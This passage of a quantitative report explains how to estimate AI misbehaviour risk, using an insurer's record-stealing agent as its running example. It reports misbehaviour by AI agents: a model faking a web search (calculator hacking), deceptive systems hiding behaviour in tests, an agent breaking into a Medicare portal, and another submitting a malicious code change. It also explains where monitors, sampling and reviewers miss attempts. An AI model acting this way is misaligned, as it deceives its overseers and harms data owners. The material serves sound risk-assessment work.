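Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

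p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the attempt rate at about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 runs with no attempts. At 2,000 sessions a year, that is up to 0.6 expected attempts a year, 15 times the 0.04 that the insurer expects from its agent.

The bound is not a best guess of the rate. To avoid estimates of exactly zero, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) adds half a case to the count and one to the number of trials. For the insurer's test, this gives 0.5/10,001, or about 1 in 20,000. The bound also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is lower. To make that claim, the analyst must say how probable each rate was before the test.

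The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of test runs, which is a problem at deployment scale. If customers will run the agent a million times, 10,000 clean test runs are still consistent with up to 300 expected attempts. Lowering the bound to one expected attempt takes three million clean runs. Keeping the chance of *any* attempt below 5% takes about 58 million, far more runs than the customers will make.

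To forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often it misbehaved in simulated conversations. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the model write the next reply. They point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

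They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations from after the release of GPT-5.4. If a behaviour never occurred in that sample, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 4 per million on its rate. They used a higher threshold of 29 per million because they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. A behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 29,000 times in a billion conversations.

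A larger sample doesn't help if the test differs from real use. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The rule of three assumes there are no such differences, and this assumption can also fail when a model recognises tests.

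### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Testers can also search for failures by trying prompts designed to make the agent misbehave. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding a failure does not establish its probability. A prompt that makes the insurer's agent steal the records shows that theft is possible, but not how often anyone will write such a prompt.

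Research on this problem for AI catastrophes starts from Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour by studying the network's internal workings, without finding any input that causes it. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. More generally, the researchers would describe the spread of activity in one layer of the network with a simple probability distribution, work out what that implies for the next layer, and continue to the output.

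The weak point is the assumption that the 20 features switch on independently. If they always switch on together, the probability is 1 in 100. The center also reports that its methods had not yet outperformed *importance sampling*, an older statistical technique.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from ordinary tests to larger deployments. For each prompt they measure an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They can measure this even when it is far smaller than one divided by the number of tests, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so testers can calculate the chance of a specific short output without waiting for it to appear. Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger deployment will include worse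 ones.

The forecast relies on a regularity in how the worst prompts get worse. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has dropped from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5 again:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of the behaviour on the worst prompt |
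|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

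In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst-prompt risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and moving its own weights or important information elsewhere. The questions about moving weights or information are closest to the insurer's worry. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

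Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere, and choosing an answer differs greatly from copying a database over dozens of steps. They made forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, assuming that prompts in deployment would resemble those in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose testers modify the insurer's agent so that it tries to steal records in 50 of 500 runs. For each of those 50 runs, they calculate how much less likely the original agent was to produce exactly that run. If it was always 500 times less likely, the original agent's estimated attempt rate is 50/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, 500 runs of the original agent would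 have had only about a 10% chance of including even one attempt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often language models give harmful answers. The most likely response from one model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. By shifting a model's internal activity towards harmful responses, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the others.

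Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by adjusting the model's weights. They checked their estimates on two small models, using events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 128 samples gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated trials, on average. That is precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. However, the modified model may misbehave in different ways from the original. If the insurer's modified agent always emails the records, while the original would sometimes upload them, the estimate can miss the uploads.

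These two methods require access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that testers can only query, and applies it to 12 models, including two frontier models. It measures excessive use of computing resources, a behaviour that is easier to score than attempted theft.

### Independent lapses or a shared disposition

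The same average rate can describe a model that occasionally slips or a model that might have something wrong with it. Suppose customers will run an agent a million times. One hypothesis is that attempts are *lapses*, with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of an attempt in each run. The other is that there is a 1% chance that training has left the model with a *disposition* to try once per 1,000 runs, and a 99% chance that it never tries. Every run uses the same model, so either all of them have the disposition or none do.

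The expected number of attempts is ten under both hypotheses (1,000,000 × 1/100,000 for lapses, and 0.01 × 1,000 for the disposition). With lapses, at least one attempt is nearly certain, since the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With the disposition, there is a 99% chance of no attempts and a 1% chance of about a thousand.

Now suppose the agent completes 10,000 test runs without an attempt. An agent prone to lapses would do this about 90% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against lapses at that rate. An agent with the disposition would do it only about once in 22,000 tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the disposition falls from 1% to

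0.01 × 0.000045 / (0.01 × 0.000045 + 0.99) ≈ 0.00000046

or about one in 2.2 million.

| | Independent lapses | Possible disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts in a million runs | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.995% | 1% |
| Expected attempts after 10,000 clean test runs | 10 | 0.0005 |
| Chance of at least one after the test | 99.995% | 0.00005% |

The test nearly eliminates the risk of an attempt under one hypothesis but barely reduces the risk from lapses. An analyst who initially gave the two hypotheses equal weight would have put the chance of any attempt at 50.5%. After the test, the chance is still about 48%, nearly all of it from lapses.

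Clean test runs make the disposition much less probable only if a model that had it would be likely to act on it during the test. If such a model tried only once per 100,000 runs, 10,000 clean runs would lower the probability of the disposition only from 1% to 0.91%. If it tried only in circumstances that the test never included, such as finding an administrator's password, the probability would stay at 1% however long the test ran.

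Which hypothesis is more realistic depends partly on the harm. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to stumble into, so a system that sometimes chooses them will take them far more often than a benign one. A disposition is therefore the bigger worry for elaborate harms, though the center also expects a deceptive system to reveal itself only rarely in testing. Sending a table to the wrong address takes one step, so a lapse could easily cause it. Neither a constant rate per run nor one rate per model describes Anthropic's incidents well, because the attempts clustered in particular situations. Four of the seven harmful runs came from one model on one exercise, and all seven came from exercises built by the same outside company.

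Permanently shutting the agent down when the operator catches the first attempt also helps more against a disposition than against lapses. Over the planned million runs, it reduces the expected number of attempts from ten to about one with lapses and to 0.01 with the disposition, because it prevents nearly all of the thousand attempts that a disposed model would otherwise make.

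## Success: capability and the steps of an attack

An attempt to take the records can fail even if the security team does nothing. The insurer's agent might never find the right table, or might lack permission to read it. To estimate the probability that an unhindered attempt succeeds, analysts usually split it into steps that must all succeed, then apply the chain rule again to those steps.

The theft might take four steps: finding the customer table, getting permission to read it, copying it into a file and sending the file out. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. For half of all attempts to succeed, as in the first example, each step would need a success probability of about 84%.

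This product allows only one try per step. With two independent tries at each step, the chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the chance of completing all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A second attempt at the whole theft helps much less. It raises the chance of success to about 12% if the agent has to start again from the beginning, and to about 19% if it can resume at the step where it failed. The 19% is the chance of succeeding with no failures (1/16) plus the chance of succeeding after exactly one failure, at any of the four steps (4 × 1/32).

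| What the agent may do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One try at each step | 6.25% |
| Two attempts, each from the beginning | 12.1% |
| Two attempts, the second resuming where the first failed | 18.75% |
| Two tries at every step | 31.6% |

Retries help only if the next try could turn out differently. If half of all companies let the agent read the table on the first try and the other half never do, the agent's chance of completing that step is 0.5 no matter how many times it tries.

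Alternative routes also raise the probability of success. Suppose sending the file by email works with probability 0.3 and uploading it works with probability 0.6. If the agent can try both and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. If it must commit to one route and picks the upload two times in three, the chance is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* labels these two cases OR and CHOICE, and uses AND for steps that must all succeed.

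Routes often share steps, which makes it easy to count chances twice. If a theft has three shared steps and two ways to send the file out, each with probability 0.5, it succeeds with probability 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. Treating these as two independent four-step paths gives 12.1%, because the agent is then counted as having a second chance at the three shared steps.

A step can also partly succeed. If an agent extracts a tenth of the customer table, that counts as a failure in a yes-or-no model, even though those customers have lost their privacy. The insurer can avoid this by defining the incident with a threshold, such as the loss of more than 1,000 records.

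### Why a benchmark score is not a success probability

An AI system's overall score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains, so it can't be read as the system's chance of completing a step in a real attack. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the 37 that Anthropic ran. It solved about 99% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones.

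The score also doesn't show how much retries would help. If a model that scores 50% has a 50% chance of solving each task on any try, ten independent tries per task would solve about 99.9% of them. But the same score could come from a model that always solves the same half of the tasks, and retries wouldn't help it solve any more.

An agent that scores 90% on a benchmark can still have a low chance of completing an attack, because the chance of failure grows with each step, as in the kill chain. Benchmark tasks also have solutions, while the insurer's systems may not contain the flaw an attacker needs. If one company in five has the flaw, an agent that exploits it 90% of the time will succeed at 18% of companies.

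The score can also be too low, because a benchmark usually tests an AI system working alone, and a skilled person using the same system might correct its mistakes.

### From scenarios to a baseline

A team led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the most developed attempt to connect benchmark scores with the probability of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the team's six-step method, and the cybersecurity report applies it to nine kinds of attack.

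The team starts by choosing scenarios. In its example, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, so the team keeps nine that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. These range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. The closest to the insurer's case is a group of one to three criminals who buy stolen logins, copy a company's data and threaten to publish it.

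The next step is to split each scenario into parameters:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The team breaks the probability of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' actions into 14 "tactics". A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack.

How finely to split an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and easier to match with a benchmark. But each further split restricts the model to particular routes and leaves out others that an expert answering a broader question might have considered. If experts imagine different routes as they answer, the combined numbers may also not describe any attack that could really happen.

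For each tactic, the experts estimate the probability of success given success at the previous tactic. The chain rule conditions on success at all earlier tactics, but the two probabilities are equal if nobody can complete a tactic without completing all the earlier ones.

Third comes a baseline without AI, which the team builds from incident statistics, industry surveys and case studies. For one scenario, intruders steal and encrypt the files of a firm with 75 to 250 employees, then demand a ransom. The baseline estimates are:

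| Step | Best guess | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery (finding the valuable data) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control (staying in contact with the malicious code) | 90% | 80–100% |
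| Exfiltration (taking the data out) | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine | 6.4% | |

Each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, but the whole attack succeeds only about 6% of the time, roughly the same as four steps at 0.5 each. The team assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives expected damage of $102 million a year. As a check, the team calculated the ransom income this implies and scaled it up to cover all similar attackers, which gave about $600 million a year. An industry estimate put worldwide ransom payments at $813 million in 2024.

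The 6.4% probability of success already accounts for the defences that a small firm normally has, because the team estimated each step against them. For the same reason, the team did not include "defence evasion" as a separate step. Multiplying the 6.4% by a separate chance of escaping detection would count some of the defences twice.

Cybersecurity experts reviewed the baselines. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert.

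### From benchmark scores to damage

To estimate what AI adds, the team considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators of what AI systems can do, and kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team assigned one of the two benchmarks to each parameter that might change with AI, and some of the matches are loose. For example, it used Cybench for the size of ransom payments because the benchmark includes cryptography tasks, and good encryption might strengthen the attacker's bargaining position. The team doubts that either benchmark is closely related to ransom size.

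The method describes each AI system by the hardest task it can solve and assumes that the system can solve all the easier ones too. Real systems do not always fit this assumption. OpenAI's coding agent, running the o3 model, solved five BountyBench tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve those 14 tasks and nothing harder, although it had failed 12 of them and solved three harder ones.

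In the fifth step, experts estimate each parameter for several levels of AI capability. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to gain wider permissions with an AI system that can reliably solve one particular BountyBench task but nothing harder. The nine cybersecurity experts mentioned earlier, out of 43 the team invited, covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. With ten parameters and five capability levels, a full set would be 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. To save time, the team did not ask about steps with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

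Between the two rounds of estimates, experts discussed some limits on what AI can change. Becoming a partner of an established ransomware gang takes more than technical skill. LockBit, for example, asked prospective partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts agreed that AI could automate much of the slow technical work, but some doubted that groups would want to make many more attacks, since this might draw attention to them. A few answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated a parameter at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

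For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come entirely from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Where human estimates existed, the gap between them and the simulated estimates averaged less than 6% for probabilities but reached 70% for quantities. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system. This is inconsistent, because the instructions said the more capable system could still solve all the easier tasks.

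The final step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each of many runs draws a random value for each parameter from a distribution fitted to an expert's answers, then multiplies the values. Every run uses only one expert's distributions, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything will produce some very high results. Mixing experts within a run would average out much of that pessimism.

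The simulation can give a very different answer from multiplying best guesses. For quantities, the team uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks ten is the most likely number of criminal groups but anything from 2 to 100 is possible, the mean is 23.7. If the most likely number is still ten but the range is 5 to 20, the mean is 10.8.

For small-firm ransomware, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' estimates gave these results. "Late-2025 AI" stands for the best benchmark scores the team had at the time, and "saturated" for a hypothetical system that can solve everything in both benchmarks:

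| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success, late-2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Probability of success, saturated | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Yearly damage, late-2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly damage, saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For late-2025 AI, the high estimate of damage is about 200 times the low one. The 1.6% isn't directly comparable with the 6.4% baseline, because it is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the baseline is a product of best guesses. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that AI makes attackers less successful. Multiplying the most likely values for the same nine steps gives about 11% with late-2025 AI and 14% with a saturated system. Comparing $102 million with $103 million is misleading for the same reason.

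### Where the uplift comes from

The team measures uplift by dividing the mean with AI by the mean without AI. It calls this ratio "efficacy uplift" for the probability of success and "volume uplift" for the total number of attacks.

In the insurer's case, AI might raise the expected number of would-be thieves by a factor of 1.5, the attempts each one makes by a factor of 2, and the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2. Volume uplift is then 3, efficacy uplift is 1.2, and expected losses rise by a factor of 3.6 if nothing else changes. The team uses logarithms to divide the increase among the three factors, because the logarithms of the factors add up to the logarithm of the total. The extra attempts per thief account for 54% of the increase, the extra thieves for 32%, and the higher chance of success for 14%.

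Unlike volume uplift, efficacy uplift has a ceiling. If AI made one step of the small-firm attack certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would at most double, and only if that step were the one that now has a 50% chance. Making every step certain would raise the overall chance about 16-fold.

Late-2025 AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur who diverts invoice payments. A saturated system increased it further. The parameter that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker. For the criminals with stolen logins, late-2025 AI did not improve the chance of success, but the increase in the number of attacks was among the largest. An insurer might therefore learn little about the risk of this kind of theft by testing whether AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

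Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall is an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This lowers the mean, as narrowing a range of 2–100 groups to 5–20 does.

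For small-firm ransomware, the human experts in some cases expected an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the same is true of the other scenarios, their results are too low. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and considers them more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. All the estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their security in response.

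### Asking for the total directly

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this procedure works better than showing experts a new AI system and asking how much damage they expect. Experts can learn far more about a system than its scores on two benchmarks. They can also allow for reactions that the multiplication leaves out, such as more attacks when attacks become more profitable and more spending on security when losses grow.

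These reactions can be as large as the original effect. If AI doubled the success rate for small-firm ransomware to 12.8%, yearly damage would be about $205 million under the formula. The higher profits might then attract twice as many groups, raising the damage to $410 million. If victims responded with better security that brought the success rate back to 6.4%, the damage would return to $205 million.

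The SaferAI team replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and pointed to older research in which splitting a question improved the estimates. Experts asked only for the total might each imagine a different scenario, and nobody would know whether they really disagreed. Separate parameters also show where the risk comes from, which helps in deciding what to protect. The team accepted that reactions by attackers and defenders matter. It could link the parameters mathematically, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of the links. It conceded that multiplying the answers together might undo the benefit of asking narrower questions.

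Roger was unconvinced that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and the organisers' choice of formula hides that disagreement.

Roger's case is stronger for forecasting total damage, since the formula holds fixed two things that are likely to change, but the team's case is stronger for deciding which step to defend. A single total contains no information about steps. The two approaches can also check each other, and the team hopes to collect direct estimates to correct its models. It has not yet compared those models with actual losses, so there is no direct evidence that either approach is more accurate here.

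### Counting people who could succeed

Few published models explain how AI cyber capabilities might lead to harm, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which builds one for self-spreading malicious programs. Another model from GovAI, a research organisation, deals with biological attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts with the number of people who could carry out an attack and does not model each technical step separately. The calculation has six parameters:

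expected yearly deaths = people × share with the ability × share not stopped × share who would try that year × chance that an attempt causes an epidemic × deaths if it does

Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups of people with different levels of training. Suppose that, of the 300 people who can use the insurer's agent, 30 are database specialists, half of whom could get the records out, and 270 are other staff, of whom 1% could. That makes 15 + 2.7 = 17.7 capable people. If AI raises the capable share by ten percentage points in both groups, the total becomes 18 + 29.7 = 47.7. The number of capable specialists is multiplied by 1.2 and the number of other capable staff by 11, so an analyst who assumed the same multiplier for both groups would get at least one of them badly wrong.

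Righetti connects this calculation with tests of AI by supposing that a randomised trial found that AI access raised the share of science and engineering graduates with the ability by ten percentage points. Such a trial compares people with and without the AI system, so its result directly gives the change in one of the formula's parameters, whereas an expert would first have to translate a benchmark score into such a change.

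Righetti also assumes that in the two less specialised groups, a larger share of capable people would try once AI can help them. This is one of the reactions that Roger finds missing from the SaferAI models. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and supplied their own parameter values. Their median results were mostly close to Righetti's, with similarly wide ranges.

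## Detection: what is noticed, and when

The first example put the chance of timely detection at 80%, but an operator rarely has direct evidence for such a figure. It is more likely to have a *catch rate*, the share of attempts that monitoring flags within the activity it covers. A high catch rate can go with a poor chance of stopping anything. The monitoring also has to see the activity, someone has to look at the flag before the records are gone, and the response has to work:

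P(timely detection) = coverage × catch rate × P(review in time | flag) × P(response works | review in time)

This is the chain rule again, so each factor applies only to the attempts that are left after the factor before it. Suppose the insurer's monitor has a catch rate of 90%, and start with 100 attempts that would succeed if nobody intervened:

| Stage | Probability | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
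| Monitoring covers the activity | 0.80 | 80 |
| Monitoring flags the attempt | 0.90 | 72 |
| Somebody reviews the flag in time | 0.75 | 54 |
| The response stops the attempt | 0.95 | 51 |

The monitor catches nine attempts in ten, but the insurer stops only about half of all attempts in time, which leaves a 0.49 chance that an attempt is not stopped. With a 0.1 chance of an attempt in the year and a 0.5 chance that it would work, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.49, or about 2.4%. This exceeds the 2% limit in the insurer's safety case. An analyst who mistook the catch rate for the chance of timely detection would have calculated 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%.

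A better monitor would hardly help here. Even if it caught every attempt, the insurer would stop only 57% of them. With the old monitor and enough staff to review every flag in time, the insurer would stop 68%.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of relevant activity that is monitored at all. For this calculation, the relevant activity is attempts. Suppose the insurer monitors its employees' sessions but not those of outside contractors, who account for 5% of sessions and 40% of attempts. Coverage is then 95% of sessions but only 60% of attempts, so 60% is the figure to use in the product.

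Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. It runs classifiers, separate programs that block a conversation when it seems to be about making biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The system did not log flags from this traffic either. Having no flags looks the same whether the traffic is harmless or nobody is checking it, which may be why the gap lasted so long. In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

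The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could check them afterwards. It had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

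This is somewhat reassuring, but by the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts are consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of the exercises. The result also depends on how well the model flags misuse. Anthropic considers real harm very unlikely, but took the gap as a sign that there may be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Some coverage is partial by design, because reading everything costs too much. The risk report describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI, and thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the sampling rates. They range from 100% of the traffic from some common agent programs, through 25% of certain potentially consequential actions, to 0.2% of some other traffic. At a given rate, coverage depends on how many actions the attempt takes. If an attempt takes 40 actions, and a monitor reads each with an independent probability of 25%, it will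 almost certainly read at least one. At 0.2%, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8%. For an attempt that takes a single action, coverage equals the sampling rate. Even these figures assume that one action is enough to reveal the attempt.

### Speed

The 0.75 in the table depends on how fast the reviewers work and how long the theft takes. If the theft ends two hours after the first flag and the reviewers reach half of the waiting flags each hour, they reach 50% in the first hour and another 25% in the second. If the theft takes only ten minutes, they reach about 11% in time. The chance of timely detection then falls from 51% to 7.5%, even though the monitor and the reviewers haven't changed.

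Many monitoring systems are not designed to detect an action before it does harm. In March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviews OpenAI's coding agents after their sessions end. If an agent can finish a theft within one session, such a system has zero chance of noticing in time, however high its catch rate. It can still stop slower harms, such as sabotaged code that goes into use a week later. The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August checks an action before it runs, so the reviewers' speed does not affect the chance of detecting the action in time.

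Published response times can be misleading because they usually start at the alert, while the insurer's calculation has to start at the beginning of the attempt. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) flagged data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the test runs within an hour, but by then the agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a real public project. In another case from Anthropic's risk report, some contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip.

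The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 was a much slower case. An OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in parliament:

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
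|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | about 19 September | 92 |

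The Australian prime minister said that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

The break-in took place between about four and five in the morning, so a delay of even a few hours would have made this a late detection. The other 87 days still mattered, because the agency could not fix a vulnerability it did not know about. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, or the day and a half the email sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

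### False alarms and the reviewers' time

Monitoring also flags innocent sessions. When attempts are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real ones so heavily that reviewers miss attempts the monitor flagged.

Suppose a provider runs the same agent for 1,000 companies like the insurer. That makes 2 million sessions a year and, at 0.1 attempts per company, 100 attempts. To keep the numbers simple, let the monitor cover everything. It flags 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions:

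| | Attempts | Innocent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 19,999 |

The probability that a flagged session contains an attempt is 90 / (90 + 19,999), or about 0.45%. A reviewer would have to read 223 flags, on average, to find one attempt. The monitor flags only one innocent session in a hundred, but there are 20,000 innocent sessions for every attempt. Even if it flagged only one innocent session in 10,000, most of its flags would still be false (200 false flags against 90 true ones).

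Suppose the reviewers can read 50 flags a week, which is roughly how many cases Anthropic's researchers review by hand, according to the report that thezvi quotes. That makes 2,600 a year, or 13% of the flags. If they choose at random, they will see about 12 of the 100 attempts, even though the monitor catches 90% of them.

The usual remedy is a second filter between the monitor and the reviewers. Anthropic has one, and by thezvi's reading of its test results, it cuts false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases also discards most of the true ones. thezvi has some reason to worry about this, but such a filter could still be a large improvement for the provider. It would cut 19,999 false flags to 108. If it kept only 40% of the real ones, 36 would remain, and the reviewers could easily read all 144. They would find 36 attempts instead of 12.

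That filter is still much stricter than necessary, because it leaves the reviewers idle most of the year. Suppose a milder filter cut false alarms only eightfold, to 2,500, and kept 80% of the real flags. The reviewers would have just enough time to read the resulting 2,572 flags, and they would find 72 attempts. But with no spare time, they would fall behind in busy weeks, and some thefts would finish before anyone looked at the flags.

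These figures are based on the assumption that flags are discarded at random. thezvi is mainly concerned that the discarded flags may follow a pattern, in which case the same sort of attempt would get through every time.

Changing the monitor can change the number of flags even if the alert threshold stays the same. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, had 16 language models score the severity of problems in 2,904 records of coding agents at work, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to give higher scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus tended to give lower ones. If the provider flags every record that scores 7 or more, switching from a model that tends to score high to one that tends to score low will reduce both false alarms and real catches. The drop in flags might be mistaken for an improvement in the agent's behaviour.

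Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows how large the base-rate problem can be. The search found only the seven harmful runs that were already known. Its first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. People would have needed more than 400 working years to read these at five minutes each, so Anthropic had Claude read them. If Claude had wrongly flagged just one in 1,000, Anthropic would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

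### What a count of incidents measures

An operator can record only the attempts it notices:

recorded attempts = attempts × P(noticed at all)

Late detections count here, so this probability is higher than the chance of timely detection. The provider cannot tell from its records alone whether the true number of attempts changed, because the share it notices may also have changed. Suppose it recorded 18 attempts last year and 36 this year. If it noticed 30% of attempts in both years, the true number doubled from 60 to 120. If better monitoring raised the share from 30% to 60%, there were 60 attempts each year. If the share rose to 90%, attempts fell from 60 to 40.

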